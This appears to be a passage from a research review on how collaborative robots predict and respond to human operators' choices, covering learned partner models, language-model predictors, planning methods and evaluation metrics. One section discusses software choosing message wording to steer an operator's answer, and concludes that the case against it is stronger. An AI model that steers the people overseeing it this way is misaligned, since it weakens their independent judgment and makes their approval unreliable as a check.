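Recent work has mostly continued to train agents without human data. For example, *Controllable Complementarity* (2025) reports that, when paired with people, agents that had practised with a variety of simulated partners outscored self-play agents in every kitchen except Forced Coordination. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports that agents that had practised with deliberately flawed partners coordinated well with 40 people, although scores with people were generally lower than scores between agents.

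An agent trained with varied partners may still fail to do the work its partner leaves undone. *PopGen* (2026) paired agents with an artificial cook that served soup but never fetched an onion. A self-play agent loaded no onions, and agents trained by two older varied-partner methods, including that of Strouse and colleagues, also kept to plating and did little. The paper's new agent loaded about five onions per game. An assembly robot that behaved like the older agents would keep offering screws to an operator who had plenty and needed someone to hold the bracket.

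By November 2026, researchers had also run the experiment that Carroll and colleagues proposed. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) write in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* that Jha and colleagues (2025) trained a self-play agent in many computer-generated kitchens, and that it worked well with new people. Zhang and colleagues varied both the kitchens and the partners, and their agent also had to predict the kitchen's next state, which depends partly on what the partner does.

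Seventy-three people played with this agent and five others in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. It scored significantly higher than the other five, although it had not trained in either kitchen and four of them had trained in both. It also predicted people's movements better than chance, though none of the six agents had learned from human recordings. The study therefore does not show whether it would beat the mixed method of Liang and colleagues. On present evidence, engineers can train a good partner without human data if they have a fast simulator and a clear score, but a modest number of recordings may still improve it.

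### Asking a language model what the operator will do

A language model can predict a choice without any recordings of the operator. The robot's software describes the situation in words, for example that the operator has just fitted the left bracket, that part A goes next to it but lies 60 cm away, and that part B lies 20 cm away but goes elsewhere. The software then prompts the model to predict which part the operator will probably take next. The model may return a single choice, or the software may read the probabilities that the model assigns to "A" and "B". Language models learn from large amounts of text, including accounts of how people do practical jobs, so a model may already contain the information that mechanics tighten opposite screws in turn. But if the description omits a relevant fact, such as that the glue on a part is still wet, the model cannot take it into account.

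Early research tested whether language models could reason about false beliefs, as in the story of Sally and Anne. *Evaluating Generative Models as Interactive Emergent Representations of Human-Like Collaborative Behavior* (Shaji, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) summarises the dispute. Kosinski (2024) found that the models could solve such problems, while Ullman (2023) and Verma and colleagues (2024) found that trivial changes to the problems made performance collapse. Although these results concern older models, they are still a reason to test a robot's model with several descriptions of the same bench, because its predictions are not much use if they change with the wording.

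Dizdarević and colleagues also tested a language model, DeepSeek-R1, at Hanabi without special training. In the two-player game it averaged 5.4 points, or 9.9 when the researchers gave it a description of the conventions that the human players follow. In the three-player game it averaged 14.6 with the description, slightly more than any of the agents limited to the small set of human games. It played only 100 games, while the other agents played 1,000, and much stronger models have appeared since.

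In an evaluation from May 2026, Shaji and colleagues had language models control characters in a two-dimensional game. A person and a character, or two characters, had to recolour four boxes to match four others. One player had an axe and the other a pickaxe, and they needed both tools to collect the right materials. The models could move, pick things up, talk and write private notes. Other language models then searched the records for five kinds of behaviour, such as considering what the partner knows or planning around what the partner is doing.

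All five kinds of behaviour appeared, both between characters and in 77 sessions with 27 people. The participants mostly rated the experience positively and liked that the characters announced their plans, though some found them slow. But the behaviours did not reliably predict success. The model that most often asked for clarification and planned around its partner finished only 50% of its sessions with another character. A model that did these things much less often, and tended to duplicate its partner's work, finished 96%.

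The study therefore shows that language models talk and plan in ways that resemble teamwork, but it did not test whether they can predict a partner's next action. The game also had no robot, and the study judged its automatic detection against one person's labels. Before using such a model as a decision model, an engineer would still have to measure how often it correctly predicts what operators do at a real workbench.

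### Training a language model on psychology experiments

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz et al., 2025) presents Centaur, a language model built to predict human choices. Centaur is an existing model, Llama, trained further on written records of 160 psychology experiments, which contain more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people in tasks such as gambling and memory tests. In nearly all of the experiments, it predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than specialised psychological models did. It also predicted choices well in three kinds of task that the training data did not include: a familiar task with a new story, a gambling task with three options instead of two, and logical reasoning problems.

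Critics question what this success means. Bowers and colleagues objected that Centaur could repeat far longer strings of digits than anyone can hold in mind, so it does not share the limits that shape human choices. Namazova and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found that Centaur predicted individual choices accurately but behaved differently from people when it generated a whole series of choices by itself. The clone in Hanabi had a similar weakness. Binz and colleagues say the model has yet to be turned into a theory of human thinking.

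The first criticism may not matter much for a robot that only needs to predict the operator's next choice, but the second matters if the robot plans several steps ahead. The larger uncertainty is whether Centaur can predict operators' choices in assembly, since it was tested on psychology experiments, none of which involved an operator choosing parts beside a robot.

### Data, new products and correction

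Neural networks need far more data than the Aachen rules or the utility weights of Nemlekar and colleagues. Varied-partner training replaces human recordings with simulated practice, but needs an enormous amount of it. Zhang and colleagues' 2026 agent practised for three billion steps, which would take about 19 years at the speed of the games Strouse and colleagues ran with people. A factory would first need a simulator that reproduces its parts, tools and workers' mistakes well enough for the practice to be useful.

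Networks also tend to be tied to the task they were trained on. Carroll and colleagues trained a separate agent for every kitchen. Zhang and colleagues' agents coped with 100 new kitchens, where agents trained in only one kitchen failed, but the ingredients and the goal stayed the same. This is closer to rearranging a workbench than to switching from assembling carburettors to assembling chairs. Weights for features such as "keep the same tool" can apply to both products, as can the list of abilities that Tisnikar and colleagues estimate for each partner. The robot can start using that list after a few tasks, without practising with a population of partners. A language model can be used for any task that someone can describe, but its accuracy on a new task is unknown until someone tests it.

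Rules and weights are also easier to correct. An operator who sees that the robot gives too much importance to adjacency can ask an engineer to lower one number. The small networks that Carroll and colleagues used as clones have nearly 9,000 weights, none of which corresponds to a nameable factor such as adjacency. Researchers can sometimes extract information from a network's internal activity. Zhang and colleagues estimated a partner's skill this way, and the estimates loosely followed people's self-reported experience. But they acknowledge that the network represents general skill better than a particular partner's intentions. To correct a clone, an engineer usually has to record more examples and retrain it.

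An operator can correct a language model in plain words, for example by adding "I leave part A until the glue has set" to the description. This is convenient, but the effect is hard to predict. In Hanabi, describing the players' conventions nearly doubled DeepSeek-R1's score with one partner but barely changed it with two. A language model can also state a reason for its prediction, but that reason may not be what produced it. An operator can therefore judge a correction better by whether the next predictions improve than by whether the model's reply appears to accept it.

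## Turning a predicted choice into the robot's action

In the example used for the noisy-rational model, the operator takes part A next with a probability of 0.83. If the robot uses this prediction as its own decision, it will also reach for A and clash with the operator 83% of the time. A robot that matches the operator's probabilities, picking A at random 83% of the time, does only slightly better. Both choose A in 0.83 × 0.83 = 69% of cases and both choose B in another 3%, so they clash 72% of the time. A robot that always reaches for B clashes only when the operator also wants B, which happens in 17% of cases.

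Whether the robot should match the operator's choice or do the opposite depends on the task. If A is a heavy casting that takes two to lift, the robot should go to A as well. If the operator has to inspect A before anything else goes on, the robot should wait. The prediction is 0.83 in every case, but the shared plan requires different actions from the robot. So the robot needs a decision model to estimate how likely each of the operator's actions is, and a score for every combination of an operator action and a robot action.

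### Acting on the most likely choice

The simplest method is to treat the operator's most likely choice as certain and pick the robot action that scores best given that choice. This takes almost no computation, and an operator can easily understand it.

Whether the robot's action helps depends heavily on the prediction being right. In Kwon and colleagues' cup-stacking experiment, the robot that predicted the wrong tower often got in the person's way.

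The method can also fail when the probabilities are accurate, because it ignores the consequences of being wrong. Suppose fetching the part the operator leaves saves 4 seconds, but a clash wastes 30 seconds because the arm makes a safety stop and has to restart. The robot could also move its gripper to a point between the two parts, which saves 1 second whichever part the operator takes.

| Robot's action | Operator takes A (83%) | Operator takes B (17%) | Average |
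|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch B immediately | Saves 4 s | Loses 30 s | Loses 1.8 s |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move between the parts | Saves 1 s | Saves 1 s | Saves 1 s |

Fetching B is the best response to the most likely choice and the worst of the three actions on average.

### Planning for everything the operator might do

A robot can avoid this mistake by planning against the whole distribution of choices. It gives each of its own actions *r* the average score

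$$\bar S(r)=\sum_h P(h)\,S(h,r)$$

where *P*(*h*) is the probability of the operator's action *h*, and *S*(*h*, *r*) is the score when the two actions happen together. In the example, the robot moves between the parts first. If the operator's hand then starts towards A and the probability rises above 91%, fetching B becomes the best action.

This method needs accurate probabilities, not just a correct ranking. If the model gives a probability of 95% when the true figure is 83%, the robot would fetch B, losing an average of 1.8 seconds instead of saving the predicted 2.3.

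Over a longer job, the robot acts on predictions of the operator's choices, but the operator's later choices also depend on what the robot has done by then. The same circularity arises in the repair task studied by You and colleagues, where a person and a robot have to repair each broken device together. They start by asking what the person would do if that person could also control the robot.

The planner first models the human and robot as one decision-maker who controls both bodies and sees everything either can see. It calculates a value for each joint action, such as the human walking to the toolbox while the robot waits by the left device. It then turns these values into probabilities with the noisy-rational formula. (You et al. use a temperature *T*, which is 1/β, so a higher *T* means a more erratic human.) Finally, it removes the human's control of the robot by adding up, for each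 human action, the probabilities of all the joint actions that include it.

At the bench, suppose the outcome is worth 10 points if the operator takes A and the robot takes B, 9 points if the operator takes B and the robot takes A, and nothing if both go for the same part. With *T* = 1, the imagined operator has a 73% probability of taking A. If A lies right beside the robot's arm, the values might be 8 and 10 instead, and the probability drops to 12%. This operator will probably leave A to the robot, a choice that no first-order model could predict.

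The planner repeats the calculation for the situations that could arise during the job, once for people who prefer to start with the left device and once for those who prefer the right. The robot then solves a POMDP to find the policy that does best on average across the predicted behaviour. The method needs only a description of the task, not recordings of people.

You and colleagues tested it on 50 pairs of simulated people with fixed habits, where one member of each pair preferred the left device and the other the right. Ten real people then played the task as a computer game, with eight rounds for each of three robots and at most 30 moves per round.

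| How the robot planned | Success with simulated people | Success with real people |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed that the human would follow a joint plan | 0% | – |
| Best response to one simulated pair | 3% | – |
| Whole distribution, *T* = 0 | 14% | 16% |
| Whole distribution, *T* = 0.3 | 79% | 81% |
| Whole distribution, *T* = 0.5 | 87% | 75% |

The second row shows how badly a robot can do when it responds perfectly to the wrong person. A robot that always succeeded with the pair it planned for, and never with anyone else, would score 2%.

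The robot with *T* = 0 had planned only for people who make near-perfect choices. Real players often forgot to collect a component and had to go back for it, which left this robot stuck in a loop. The other two robots could usually recover because they had planned for people who make mistakes. None of the ten players picked the *T* = 0 robot as the most comfortable to work with.

You and colleagues suggest that *T* = 0.3 describes people better than *T* = 0.5, but the difference is only about five rounds out of 80. All three robots in the game used the same method, so the test does not show whether that method beats a simple script, such as following the player and repairing whatever they repair. Planning on a grid of 12 cells took 38 minutes for *T* = 0.3 and 108 minutes for *T* = 0.5, and You and colleagues name scaling up as the main difficulty.

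### Giving way over the same part

*A Novel Decision-Making Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sobhani, 2023) addresses the conflict over part A more directly, using the negotiation layer from the toy-car experiment in the first section.

The robot has one model of its own choices and one of its partner's, each like a map of the table. Activation rises around the objects and the hand, and the highest peak in each map marks the object that the robot or person will probably take. The two maps influence each other in the negotiation layer. If both have a peak on the same object, the peak of whoever is approaching faster suppresses the other. When the person is faster, the robot's peak fades, and the robot switches to another object or waits. If neither is faster, the robot gives way. The robot keeps running this calculation as the hands move, so it and the person can coordinate without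 speaking.

Sobhani trained the models on recordings of people who picked up coloured blocks, alone or in pairs, to form letters and digits. The rules were to follow a given order of colours and to take the nearest block of the right colour. The individual models were right 86% of the time for people working alone but only 66% of the time for pairs, because they did not include the partner. Adding the negotiation layer raised the figure for pairs to 81%, measured on people whose recordings were not used in training. These figures average over every moment before a pick, including those when the hand had almost reached the block, so they overstate how well the robot can predict a choice in advance.

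Forty people then did the same task with a real robot arm, once with the negotiation layer and once without it.

| Average per session | With the layer | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts over a block | 0.73 | 5.85 |
| Time to finish | 440 s | 496 s |
| Blocks picked by the robot | 45% | 42% |

All three differences were statistically significant. Ten participants said the robot was faster without the layer, although the arm moved at the same speed in both conditions and the work took longer without the layer. The robot never hesitated in that condition, but it had to repeat its moves after each conflict. Thirty of the 40 participants preferred the robot with the layer, and the other ten preferred the one that seemed faster.

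In a second experiment, 40 other people worked with the full system and with the same arm controlled by a hidden human. The full system averaged 0.55 conflicts and 486 seconds, and the hidden human averaged 0.45 conflicts and 464 seconds. Seventeen participants found the full system more human-like, 17 said the same of the hidden human, and six noticed no difference. Twenty preferred working with the hidden human, and 13 preferred the full system. None of the differences in performance or questionnaire ratings was significant.

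The lack of a significant difference does not show that the two were equally good. Each participant worked with both, but Sobhani used a one-way analysis of variance, which ignores this pairing and so makes a real difference harder to detect. To test for similarity directly, Sobhani added a Bayesian test, which gave a very high probability that the differences were negligible. That result depends on what counts as negligible. For finishing time, the margin was a tenth of the longest time. This margin must be at least 49 seconds, more than twice the observed difference. For conflicts, the margin was half the maximum in any session, which was two. A difference of one conflict therefore counted as negligible, although the averages were about half a conflict.

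The hidden human also had to watch through an overhead camera, type a number for each block, and confirm or change the choice within a second. Matching this person is therefore a lower standard than matching a human partner at the table.

Sobhani and colleagues later reused the models for the toy car without retraining, with the order of the parts replacing the order of colours. The robot could reuse the negotiation layer because both jobs consist of picking up objects and putting them in place. The layer cannot handle the heavy casting, where the operator and the robot should both reach for the same part.

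### People change once the robot acts

A robot's actions also change the behaviour it is meant to predict. Of the 20 people who first met Sobhani's robot without the negotiation layer, 12 switched from working in parallel to taking turns in their second session, even though the robot in that session was much better at avoiding conflicts. People also got faster during the sessions without the layer, from 11.4 seconds per block on the first character to 10.3 on the last, while the change with the layer was small and not significant. Participants were apparently compensating for the robot's faults, but a decision model learned from these sessions might represent their turn-taking as a preference.

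Nikolaidis, who had developed cross-training with Shah, later studied robots that use people's willingness to adapt. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) explains the idea with a person and a robot carrying a table that they can turn clockwise or anticlockwise. If they pull in different directions, the person may switch to the robot's direction at the next step. The person's adaptability, α, describes how ready they are to switch. The model assumes that people judge what the robot is doing from its last few moves, since they have little time to think.

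The robot does not know α at first, so it has to estimate it from how the person responds. Suppose the person is equally likely to be adaptable, with an 80% chance of switching when the robot insists, or stubborn, with a 10% chance. The robot knows that clockwise would save 10 seconds, while each moment of disagreement costs 4. The overall chance of a switch is 45%, so insisting once is worth 0.45 × 10 − 0.55 × 4 = 2.3 seconds on average. If the person does not switch, the probability that they are adaptable falls to 18%, and the chance that they will switch next time falls to 23%. Insisting again would lose 0.8 seconds on average, so the robot should give way. (These numbers are invented.)

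*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017) tested this approach in a task where a person guides a robot towards one of several goals and the robot helps. The experiment compared three robots:

- **One-way adaptation.** The robot always helped the person reach the goal they had chosen. This gave the worst performance, because people guided it towards a poorer goal, but the highest trust ratings.
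- **No adaptation.** The robot always went to the best goal. Its performance was the best possible by definition, but people trusted it less.
- **Mutual adaptation.** The robot guided people who seemed willing to change and followed the others. Teams performed better than with one-way adaptation, and people trusted this robot more than the one that never adapted. Their trust was not significantly lower than in the robot that always followed them.

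*Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) reports the same pattern in experiments on carrying objects, moving around people and shared control. Many participants adapted to the robot, which explains the improvement over a robot that only follows.

This method assumes that the robot has correctly identified the better goal. That was true in these experiments because the researchers had defined the task. At a workbench, the robot may favor one assembly order only because its model doesn't account for wet glue. A stubborn operator would then protect the product by refusing to switch, while an adaptable one would switch and make the mistake. The method is therefore safest where engineers can check the robot's choice independently, for example by timing both orders.

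### When the robot's model and the operator's disagree

The robot can use words instead of pulling in its own direction. Tabrez and colleagues describe a related model from Nikolaidis's group in which the person responds sensibly to the robot but may misjudge what is best for the team. The robot chooses between giving the person information and doing the best it can with what the person already believes.

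If the robot doesn't know what the operator wants, it can ask. In the example with the 30-second clash, suppose asking takes 2 seconds. The answer lets the robot fetch the right part, which saves 4 seconds. The net gain is 2 seconds, compared with 1 second from moving between the parts. If the probability that the operator will take A is above 94%, the robot saves more time on average by fetching B without asking.

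If the operator lacks a fact, the robot can supply it. *Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks* (Favier, Shekhar and Alami, 2022) describes a planner that tracks what the human believes and works out when to speak. It distinguishes facts that people can see for themselves from facts they know only if they watched something happen. In one example, a robot adds sugar to a man's coffee and pushes the cup towards him while he is not paying attention. When he looks again, he can see that the cup has moved but not that it contains sugar.

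The robot speaks only if the person's false belief would change what they could do next or what their action would achieve. It then searches for the smallest set of facts that would fix the problem. Suppose the robot glues a joint at the bench while the operator is away. When the operator returns, they can see that the joint is in place but not that the glue is still wet. If they could fit part A onto the joint straight away, the robot should mention only the wet glue.

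Favier and colleagues tested the planner in simulation, without human participants, on two tasks: cooking pasta and packing boxes. In seven-eighths of the starting situations, the human and the robot had different beliefs. An earlier planner, which assumed that everyone notices every action, produced workable plans 22% of the time. The new planner always produced workable plans, and 62% of them included communication. In the remaining cases, the human either had no false belief that mattered or could correct one by looking around.

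The 100% means the plans were valid under the planner's own assumptions about what people notice. A real operator might look at the joint and not notice it. The planner also assumes that the robot always knows the true state of the world, so the robot can correct the human but not the reverse.

The assistive robot in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, a wheelchair-mounted arm for people with severe motor impairments, can also correct its own information about the world. When the robot doesn't offer an action, the user can ask why, for example why it cannot grasp the greenish cup. A language model compares the question with the robot's information to find the mismatch. The robot may have no information about that type of object or may not have detected this one. It may never have learned the action, or something may be blocking the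 action, such as a microwave door recorded as closed. If the user replies that the door is open, the robot updates its record and offers the action again.

The researchers tested the system on 40 recorded situations, each run three times. It correctly explained why an object was missing in every case, and what was blocking an action in 79% of cases. Some of the errors occurred because the robot's records listed a kitchen cabinet under its IKEA product name, which the language model sometimes misinterpreted as a bag. Adding a short dictionary raised the 79% figure to 92%. The system's suggested fixes, such as where to move the wheelchair for a better view, were right 78% of the time. In the demonstrations with the real robot, the experimenters gave the commands themselves, so the study does not show whether users would understand the explanations or find them helpful.

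Accepting the user's word makes sense when the user can see the microwave and the robot has misread it. It would be risky with the glue, because an operator who wrongly says that the joint has set would pass the mistake on to the robot, which could then no longer offer a second opinion. A robot with a sensor on the joint should report the reading before changing its record.

### Choosing words to steer the operator

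A model of the operator's choices can also be used to influence them. De Souza and colleagues studied how people answered requests from rescue drones. They propose using their model to choose the wording most likely to produce the answer an organisation wants. Favier and colleagues argue more generally that a robot cannot dictate a person's choice but can create circumstances that encourage useful actions or prevent errors.

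The best argument for framing is that the drone has to describe the odds somehow. "60% likely to be useful" and "40% likely to be wasted" are both true, but neither is neutral. The organisation may know things the operator can't consider in ten seconds, such as how many kits other teams will need. It could also use the wording to counteract a known bias, and the operator can still refuse.

However, an organisation that has relevant information can usually share it. The operator can weigh or reject a reason such as "More kits arrive at noon", but changing "useful" to "wasted" gives them no new reason to consider. The operator is also there to check the drone's request. If software picks the wording that will get a yes, the operator's approval is weaker evidence that the request was sound, yet the operator is still responsible for the decision. The steered answers may then go into the records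 used to update the model, and the effect of the wording could be recorded as the operator's preference.

The effect of wording in the drone experiment was too small for any operator to notice, though it could add up for an organisation that makes thousands of these requests. The experiment did not measure whether any kit helped a victim, so it provides no evidence that steering leads to better decisions. On balance, the case against steering is stronger wherever the operator's job is to judge independently. A drone could give both figures in the same message, which would at least avoid wording chosen to steer the operator.

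### Letting operators set the robot's role

Operators can also adjust the robot themselves. In *Operators and their human–robot interdependencies*, Wolffgramm, Corporaal and Groen (2025) had 40 students assemble five customised keyboards by hand and then five more with a cobot. The cobot could fetch the keyboards, scan their barcodes, collect the keys and inspect the result. They randomly assigned the students to three groups with different levels of control. All the students could pause the cobot. The second group could also change its speed and decide which of the four jobs it did, and the third could change its programs as well.

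The researchers tested whether the students were still paying attention by having the cobot deliver some wrong keys, which the students should have left alone. They also asked questions about the state of the work.

| | Pause only | Speed and jobs too | Programs too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 15 | 13 | 12 |
| Keyboards finished faster than by hand | 21% | 44% | 36% |
| Change in the share of keyboards both correct and on time | +7% | 0% | −9% |
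| Dealt with most of the wrong keys | 6 of 15 | 4 of 11 | 8 of 11 |
| Passed all the awareness tests | 9 of 15 | 5 of 13 | 8 of 12 |

Of the 13 students in the second group, who could change the cobot's role, 12 made it faster and ten took over some of its jobs, usually fetching and scanning, which they thought they could do more quickly. But many then struggled to keep up with the pace they had set, and they failed to notice wrong keys. Wolffgramm and colleagues conclude that people used their freedom mainly to save time and often made their own work more demanding.

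Half of the third group changed a program, and they often needed help. When two students tried it alone, their cobot left out keys or stopped in unexpected places. Others did not change the programs because they felt short of time. The third group's good result with the wrong keys came partly from students who had deleted the faulty step from the program. Deleting it was a sensible use of control, but it does not show that they were more alert.

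Even with more control, students took longer on most keyboards with the cobot than by hand, although they had already practised on the same five. The groups were small, and each student worked with the cobot for 45 minutes at most, so the differences between groups are only suggestive. The clearest finding is that no single arrangement suited everyone. The cobot tended to help students who were slow by hand, but it often slowed those who were already fast.

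This cobot had no model of its operator, so the students could change what it did but had no prediction of their behaviour to inspect. In the studies that modelled people, the players and block-builders could influence the robot's predictions only through their actions. The players in You and colleagues' study did not see the probabilities behind the robot's moves, and Sobhani's participants did not see the maps. The mutual-adaptation robot inferred people's willingness to change from whether they gave way. Favier and colleagues' planner tracks a person's beliefs, but no real person has used it. The wheelchair robot comes closest to letting users correct a model of themselves, but they correct its model of the world instead, and its designers deliberately left out a full model of the user.

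None of these studies shows what happens when operators can read and edit the robot's model of them, although the techniques exist separately. Participants in Ma and colleagues' experiment could edit the rules that described their own decisions, and Nemlekar and colleagues let people tell the robot which feature it had missed. At the bench, a screen might state that the robot expects the operator to take A because it adjoins the last part. The operator could then correct the reason as well as the prediction. The screen would also reveal the operator's habits to anyone else who could read it, including a supervisor, so the factory would have to decide who has access.

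## Testing a decision model against human choices

To test a decision model, an engineer needs a record of what the operator chose and what else they could have chosen. The operator's choice of part A tests the model only if another part was also within reach, because every model predicts A when it is the only part left. Suppose a job has ten steps, four of which leave the operator no alternative. A model that guesses at random between two parts at each of the other six steps will get seven steps right on average, even though it contains no information about the operator.

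Camera tracking can also introduce errors into the record of people's choices. Höllerich had 24 people build and dismantle toy-block structures with a robot arm while a camera tracked the blocks. When a hand hid part of the structure, the software sometimes logged a block that nobody had placed and then logged its removal. Höllerich filtered out such errors, listed the useful alternatives at each step, and ignored steps that had only one.

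The engineer then fits the model to some of the choices and uses it to predict the others, known as held-out choices. Without this separation, a program that stored every recorded situation and choice could score 100% and still be unable to predict anything new. Adjusting a model's settings counts as fitting too. One of Höllerich's models was a Markov chain, which predicts the next action from how often it followed earlier ones. Höllerich tried looking back one to four actions and picked three because accuracy on the held-out data stopped improving after that. Höllerich then used the same data to compare the chain with other models, which gives the chain a slight advantage.

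The lowest baseline for a decision model is chance, and the next is a simple rule such as "take the nearest part". In Höllerich's tests on new people, a neural network beat random guessing by about 33 percentage points. Fixed assembly rules that needed no training beat random guessing by about 15 points, so nearly half of the network's gain over chance was possible without learning.

The operator's own consistency limits how accurate a model can be. Suppose an operator faces the same choice many times and chooses A over B 83% of the time, in no particular pattern. No model can be expected to predict more than 83% of these choices correctly, so an accuracy of 80% is nearly as good as possible. An engineer can estimate this limit by repeating situations. Two of the operator's choices would match with a probability of 0.83² + 0.17² = 72%, so if repeated choices match 72% of the time, the limit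 is about 83%. This estimate assumes that all the situations are equally hard to predict and that the operator doesn't learn or tire between them. Höllerich did not compare the model with this limit, although participants built and dismantled the same structure four to ten times with each version of the robot.

### Holding out choices, people or tasks

Holding out some of one operator's choices from the training data tests whether the model can predict that operator's further choices. Holding out all the choices of some operators tests whether it can predict someone new, and holding out a task tests whether it still works when the product changes. A model that learns that one operator always starts on the left could pass the first test and fail the other two.

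De Souza and colleagues tested their model on held-out answers to the drones, but had fitted it to other answers from the same people. Kwon and colleagues' maze study and Nemlekar and colleagues' aeroplane studies fitted the model to a person's choices in one task and tested it on the same person's choices in another. Centaur was tested on people who were not in its training data and, in a few cases, on tasks that were not in it either.

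Höllerich first trained each model on 23 participants and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for all 24. Höllerich then trained each model on about 80% of one participant's runs and tested it on the rest. The Markov chain did worse in the second test, by 20 percentage points for picking up blocks and 9 for placing them, because having far less training data outweighed the advantage of learning from the same person. The neural network did equally well in both tests, probably because its inputs described the blocks' positions directly, so it needed fewer examples.

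The robot has to predict a person's later choices from earlier ones, and neither test quite matches that problem. A random split lets a model learn from someone's ninth run to predict their third. When Höllerich trained the network only on each participant's first few runs, its accuracy soon stopped improving and stayed lower than in both other tests. Höllerich suspects the network was too sensitive to the first examples and recommends retraining it from scratch once there is enough data.

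### When two equally accurate models differ

Accuracy is the proportion of choices in which the person chose the option the model rated most probable, regardless of how confident the model was. Log loss accounts for confidence by averaging −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the person's choice. Behaviour cloning minimises log loss on the training data, while testing uses held-out choices.

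Suppose two models each correctly predict eight out of ten choices between two parts. One always assigns a probability of 83% to the option it predicts, and the other always assigns 99%.

| | Cautious model | Confident model | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss for each correct prediction | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.69 |
| Loss for each wrong prediction | 1.77 | 4.61 | 0.69 |
| Log loss over the ten choices | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.69 |

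The confident model scores worse than a coin toss because its two mistakes add so much to its log loss. If it had given the chosen part a probability of zero even once, its log loss would be infinite, which is a problem for rules that exclude options entirely.

The difference between the models determines whether the robot saves or loses time. In the previous section's example, the robot should fetch the part that the operator leaves only if it is more than 91% sure which one that is. With the cautious model, it moves between the parts instead and saves 1 second per choice. With the confident model, it fetches a part immediately but is right only eight times out of ten, so it loses an average of 2.8 seconds per choice.

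The confident model is badly calibrated. A model is well calibrated if, when it gives an option an 83% probability, the person chooses that option about 83% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. To check this, an engineer sorts the predictions into groups, such as all those between 80% and 90%, and compares each group's average probability with the share that came true.

Even ten choices are strong evidence against the confident model. If its favoured option were correct 99% of the time, it would make two or more mistakes in ten choices only about once in 230 tests. But ten choices can't show that the cautious model's 83% is right, because a model whose favoured option was correct only 70% of the time would still get at least eight right in 38% of tests. The engineer would need hundreds of choices to estimate the probability to within a few percentage points.

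Overconfidence is often easy to correct. In the noisy-rational formula, dividing the confident model's β by 3.3 reduces its 99% predictions to 80%. The model still favours the same parts, but its log loss falls to 0.50. The engineer should choose the new β on data separate from the final test data, or the test will overstate how well the model predicts.

A well-calibrated model can still be useless to the robot. If an operator takes the left part half the time, a model that always predicts 50% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the robot anticipate any particular choice. Log loss penalises both uninformative and overconfident predictions, so it is a better single score than calibration. If the log loss is poor, a calibration check can show which of the two faults caused it.

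### Recovering known settings

A model can predict an operator's choices well even when its weights are wrong. This matters when a robot uses the weights for a new layout or to judge what the operator wants. In a parameter-recovery test, engineers choose some weights, simulate an operator who follows them, fit the model to the simulated choices, and check whether the fit recovers the original weights.

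The operator gives a part 2 points for adjacency and subtracts 1 point per metre, with β = 1. At the original bench, an operator who gives 2.8 points for adjacency and subtracts 3 per metre would choose in exactly the same way, so the test fails no matter how many choices the engineers simulate there.

The engineers could add a second layout in which A is 1.4 m farther away than B, instead of 0.4 m. The first operator would then take A with a probability of 65% and the second with a probability of 20%. But with 20 choices in each layout, the estimated distance penalty would still typically be off by about 0.8 from its true value of 1. Reducing that error to 0.2 would take nearly 600 choices in total. It is better to find this out by simulation before asking an operator to spend a morning fitting parts.

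Parameter recovery tests the method but not whether the model describes people accurately, because the simulated operator follows the model by design. Brooks and Szafir came closer to a recovery test with real people. They recruited 102 people online to move a character across a grid and past a virtual robot. Before each set of trials, they told participants whether the robot would stand still, move at random, head for the participant's starting point, or chase the participant. Participants could begin only after correctly predicting the robot's next move in a sample situation, so the researchers had good reason to think they knew what each person expected. They then used a program to infer this expectation from the person's moves. The moves contained information about it, but the inferences were noisy.

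### Do people choose the same way in a browser?

Collecting hundreds of choices in a laboratory is slow. In *Comparing the Consistency of User Studies Conducted in Simulations and Laboratory Settings*, Hümmer, Riedelbauch and Henrich (2024) tested whether studies run in a browser could replace laboratory studies. They want to build simulated workers for testing robot systems, using choices collected online from large numbers of people.

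Hümmer and colleagues randomly assigned 29 people, with an average age of about 26, to work with a real robot arm or a browser simulation of it. Participants placed blocks alongside the robot to match a picture. They built two substructures in the first task and three identical towers in the second. Dragging a block with a mouse is faster than moving one by hand, so a traffic light showed participants when they could pick up the next block. The researchers adjusted the light's delay so that people worked at the same speed relative to the robot in both settings.

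The researchers gave each position in the structure a letter, so a person's order of work became a string of letters. They compared the strings by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. ABCD and ABD are one edit apart. The researchers needed a measure that works for strings of different lengths because the robot placed some of the blocks itself.

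Edit distance measures differences in order, which are not always differences in strategy. Suppose three towers, each three blocks high, are labelled ABC, DEF and GHI from bottom to top. Building in layers from left to right produces ADGBEHCFI. Building the layers from right to left produces GDAHEBIFC, which is six edits from the first string. But ABCDEFGHI, which finishes one tower at a time, is also six edits from the first string. The distances therefore need interpretation, and Hümmer and colleagues looked for a plausible strategy behind each group of similar strings.

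They report how many people followed each strategy and how many of those were in the simulation. The laboratory figures below are the remainder.

| Strategy | Laboratory | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| **First task** | | |
| Front substructure first | 7 | 4 |
| Rear substructure first | 4 | 6 |
| Alternated between the two | 2 | 6 |
| *Total* | *13* | *16* |
| **Second task** | | |
| Layer by layer | 13 | 13 |
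| One tower at a time | 1 | 2 |
| *Total* | *14* | *15* |

The totals can't both be right, because the same people did both tasks. At least one person is in the wrong column. This makes little difference to the overall pattern, but it matters in groups this small.

Hümmer and colleagues conclude that people's assembly decisions are consistent across the two settings. The second task supports this fairly well. In it, 26 of the 29 people built layer by layer, as the Aachen builders tended to do, and this habit was about equally common in both settings.

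The results for the first task are much less clear. Six of the 16 people in the simulation alternated between substructures, but only two of the 13 in the laboratory did. A chi-squared test on all three strategies gives p = 0.23, so the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. But the data are also compatible with a large effect. The difference in the share of people who alternated is 22 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −9 to +53.

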